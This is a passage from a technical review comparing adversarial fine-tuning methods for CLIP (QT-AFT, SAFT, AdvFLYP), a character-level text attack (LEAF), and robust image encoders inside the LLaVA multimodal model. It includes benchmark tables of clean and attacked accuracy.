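Three recent methods try to keep CLIP's generality by changing what the attacked images have to match. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) uses a caption for each image (QT-AFT). Zhang, Huang and colleagues use several descriptions of each class (SAFT). *Finetune Like You Pretrain* uses CLIP's own training loss on web data (AdvFLYP). Each method used the same perturbation budget for training and testing. The results are zero-shot averages over 14 to 16 datasets, but the rows can't be used to rank the methods because the networks and datasets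 differ.

| Method | Fine-tuning data | Epochs | Training attack | Budget | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QT-AFT | ImageNet, one caption per image | 2 | PGD-10 | 4/255 | 51.6% | 25.8% |
| SAFT | Tiny-ImageNet, five descriptions per class | 10 | PGD-2 | 1/255 | 55.3% | 30.1% |
| AdvFLYP | 1 million web image-text pairs | until 10 epochs bring no gain | PGD-2 | 1/255 | 55.8% | 37.7% |

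#### QT-AFT: captions

QT-AFT trains with captions, which can describe things a class label omits, such as the beach, red ball and child in a photograph labelled "dog". Before training starts, a vision-language model with eight billion parameters describes each ImageNet image in about 50 words. The training loss is the FARE distance plus ten times a contrastive loss between the attacked images and their captions, similar to AdvXL's.

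The attack then pushes images away from everything the caption mentions. Clean images had an average similarity of 0.313 to their captions. TeCoA's attack lowered it to 0.203, FARE's to 0.157 and QT-AFT's to 0.091.

Waseda and colleagues compared the methods on a ViT-B/16, using 1,000 images per dataset. PMG-AFT is TeCoA with a penalty for deviating from the original CLIP's outputs, and TGA-ZSR adds a penalty that keeps the network's attention where the original's was. The last column is recalculated from their results, leaving out PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images.

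| Fine-tuning | Clean | AutoAttack, 16 datasets | AutoAttack, without PCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 43.3% | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| PMG-AFT | 43.1% | 23.6% | 21.9% |
| TGA-ZSR | 51.1% | 10.3% | 10.9% |
| FARE | 50.3% | 22.4% | 20.7% |
| QT-AFT | 51.6% | 25.8% | 24.6% |

PCAM should be left out of the average because FARE scores 48.0% on it both with and without an attack. A network that gives every image the same label gets that score, and an attack can't change its predictions. Without PCAM, FARE falls behind TeCoA, while QT-AFT keeps its lead. Removing PCAM also lowers FARE's ranking with the larger ViT-L/14. QT-AFT averages 24.7% and FARE 25.5% with PCAM included, but QT-AFT leads 24.3% to 23.5% without it.

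QT-AFT is no help to someone who only wants to classify ImageNet. It reaches 19.6% robust accuracy there, and TeCoA reaches 32.8%.

Captions seem to matter, since replacing them with class labels lowered zero-shot robust accuracy to 23.3%. It is less clear which words matter. Waseda and colleagues concluded that descriptive words help because robust accuracy fell to 24.3% when they removed all adjectives and adverbs. But captions reduced to nouns, which also lack adjectives, gave 25.6%. Differences of about one percentage point may be noise.

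#### SAFT: descriptions of each class

Zhang, Huang and colleagues started from a weakness in the training attack. They attacked images of six animal classes by lowering each image's similarity to "a photo of a" followed by the class name. This lowered the similarity to that sentence for every image, but it lowered the similarity to longer descriptions of the same animal for only 65% of them.

SAFT has a language model write descriptions of each class. It keeps only the five closest to the class name, because language models sometimes invent details. The attack lowers the image's average similarity to these five descriptions. Without the filtering step, zero-shot robust accuracy under PGD-100 fell from 35.35% to 33.64%.

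On one A100 graphics card, SAFT took 1,098 seconds per epoch and used 39 GB of memory, compared with 801 seconds and 14 GB for TeCoA. SAFT's ten epochs therefore take about three hours.

SAFT beats TGA-ZSR, whose loss it builds on, by 3.9 points under PGD-100 but by only 1.2 under AutoAttack (30.06% against 28.89%). However, *Finetune Like You Pretrain* reports that TGA-ZSR's accuracy is 37.93% under PGD-10 and only 0.07% under AutoAttack, at the same budget and on the same type of network. Such a large drop is a strong sign of gradient masking. The two groups fine-tuned on different data (Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet), but that alone seems unlikely to explain the gap between 28.89% and 0.07%. SAFT needs an independent test before anyone relies on it.

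#### AdvFLYP: the pretraining loss

AdvFLYP continues CLIP's training on attacked images, with the text encoder frozen. Because the contrastive loss compares every image with every caption in the minibatch, the attack perturbs all the images jointly. Web captions are noisy, so the full version adds separate penalties for changes in the image vectors and in the matching probabilities. The table shows averages over 14 datasets for a ViT-B/32 fine-tuned by each method with perturbations of up to 1/255.

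| Fine-tuning | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.03% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| FARE | 59.45% | 20.97% | 0.14% |
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 32.17% | 2.49% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25% | 33.89% | 2.26% |
| AdvFLYP, no penalties | 54.27% | 34.94% | 4.15% |
| AdvFLYP, both penalties | 55.84% | 37.74% | 3.98% |

The penalty on probabilities alone raised robust accuracy to 37.40%, and the penalty on vectors alone raised clean accuracy to 57.50%.

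*Finetune Like You Pretrain* includes an experiment that replaces web pairs with ImageNet images and generated captions. With the same loss and penalties, this reached 36.93%, which keeps about four fifths of the improvement over PMG-AFT. ImageNet with good captions therefore seems to be nearly as useful as web data, although the paper credits much of the gain to the web data. The results for QT-AFT also fit this interpretation.

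FARE does much worse here than in Waseda and colleagues' tests, trailing TeCoA by 11 points. The most likely reason is the training attack, which used two steps here and ten in their tests. Two steps may be too few for a loss whose gradient starts at zero.

The last column shows that all of these models lose most of their 1/255 robustness at 4/255, the budget of the large ImageNet runs.

#### Attacks on the text

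A robust image encoder does not protect against an attacker who can change the text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues fine-tuned the text encoder with a FARE-style loss against misspellings. Characters can't be changed by small continuous amounts as pixels can, so their attack, LEAF, tries random edits. It tests a space at each of 50 random positions in the sentence, one at a time, picks the position where the loss is highest, and tries 50 random characters there. LEAF can evaluate each round of 50 candidates together for a whole minibatch.

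LEAF's attack on 128 sentences took 3.2 seconds, compared with 15.2 seconds for the fastest version of an earlier method, and the two methods produced about equally robust encoders. On a ViT-L/14, LEAF raised accuracy in classifying news topics from 44.5% to 63.3% when one character of the text was changed.

### Robust encoders inside multimodal language models

Many multimodal language models use a CLIP encoder to process images. A projection layer converts the encoder's output into vectors similar to word vectors, which a language model uses to answer questions about the image. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) put different robust encoders into one such model, the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5.

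The table averages scores over two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets, with 500 images from each. Caption scores use CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions and can exceed 100. The attack is an ensemble of Auto-PGD runs at 8/255, twice the budget used to train the robust encoders. Sim-CLIP is a fine-tuning method related to FARE, and AdvXL is the web-scale pretraining method from the previous section.

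| Image encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE, ViT-L | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP, ViT-L | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| AdvXL pretraining only, ViT-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXL with ImageNet stages, ViT-H | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6% | 21.3% |

The fine-tuned encoders do worse than the adversarially pretrained one on every measure. The ViT-L encoders are all the same size, so model size does not explain the gap. That was the main doubt about the earlier comparison, in which ΔCLIP was larger than its rivals. Under a weaker attack at 4/255, the gap is smaller but still wide, with caption scores of 55.0 for FARE and 81.5 for AdvXL.

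Malik and colleagues think that requiring fine-tuned encoders to stay close to CLIP's original vectors limits how robust they can become. That may be right, but their experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of the amount of training, because AdvXL had vastly more adversarial training, on far more varied images.

AdvXL provides the clearest evidence of what models lose when fine-tuned on ImageNet. Its ViT-H scored 100.0 on clean captioning and 44.2 under attack before the final ImageNet stages, and 82.9 and 32.9 after them. Its clean accuracy on questions that require reading text in the image fell from 42.3% to 21.0%.

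A test that needs little compute can identify unsuitable encoders before anyone trains a whole multimodal model. Malik and colleagues fit a single linear layer that maps a robust encoder's vectors onto CLIP's, then measure zero-shot robust accuracy using the mapped vectors. Networks adversarially trained on ImageNet alone did poorly on this test. The one they later put into LLaVA, a ViT-B, also did worse than FARE, though it is a smaller network.

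#### Adversarial training of the whole model

The remaining option is to attack the multimodal model during its own fine-tuning. Malik and colleagues do this while training the projection layer and low-rank adapters in the language model. The adapters reduce the number of trained parameters, but each attack step still has to backpropagate from the answer through the language model's seven billion parameters and the image encoder to the pixels.

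This failed with ordinary CLIP as the encoder. The clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and scores under the ensemble attack stayed at zero. Wang, Xie and colleagues also report that their model "completely crashed" when they tried it. Malik and colleagues' default setup keeps the image encoder frozen, so the language side probably had to work with vectors that the attack had already corrupted.

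The same training improved robustness when it started from the AdvXL ViT-L. Under attack, the caption score rose from 41.6 to 43.5 and answer accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%, while the clean scores fell by 4.0 and 2.5 points respectively. Training the image encoder as well lowered the caption score under attack to 35.1, so even an encoder that is already robust can lose robustness in fine-tuning.

Robust encoders can also make a model more likely to report objects that aren't in the picture. On a test of this, where higher scores are better, LLaVA scored 86.4 with ordinary CLIP, 77.1 with FARE and 83.4 with AdvXL. Adversarial training of the whole model raised the AdvXL score to 84.8.

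### One attack step in fine-tuning

Most of these methods use two to ten attack steps. Malik and colleagues also tried one step and five, always with the frozen AdvXL encoder:

| Attack steps in training | Captions, attacked | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 41.6 | 25.9% |
| 1 | 42.1 | 27.3% |
| 3 | 43.5 | 30.2% |
| 5 | 42.7 | 29.8% |

Single-step training didn't collapse, but it brought only about a third of the improvement or less. The test was also mild, because the robust encoder, which provides most of the model's resistance to the attack, was frozen during training.

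Singh and colleagues' one-step run on ImageNet is more informative because it trained every weight of a pretrained network and still came within 1.1 points of the two-step run.

A single step looks promising for CLIP at 1/255. Plain FGSM training was stable at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN in de Jorge and colleagues' tests. Going from two steps to one would cut the number of passes by a third. Training for only a few epochs doesn't protect against collapse, though. Pan's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed after about 8,000 weight updates, and two epochs on ImageNet with minibatches of 128 take 20,000. Fine-tuning does use much lower learning rates, which may matter more than the number of updates.
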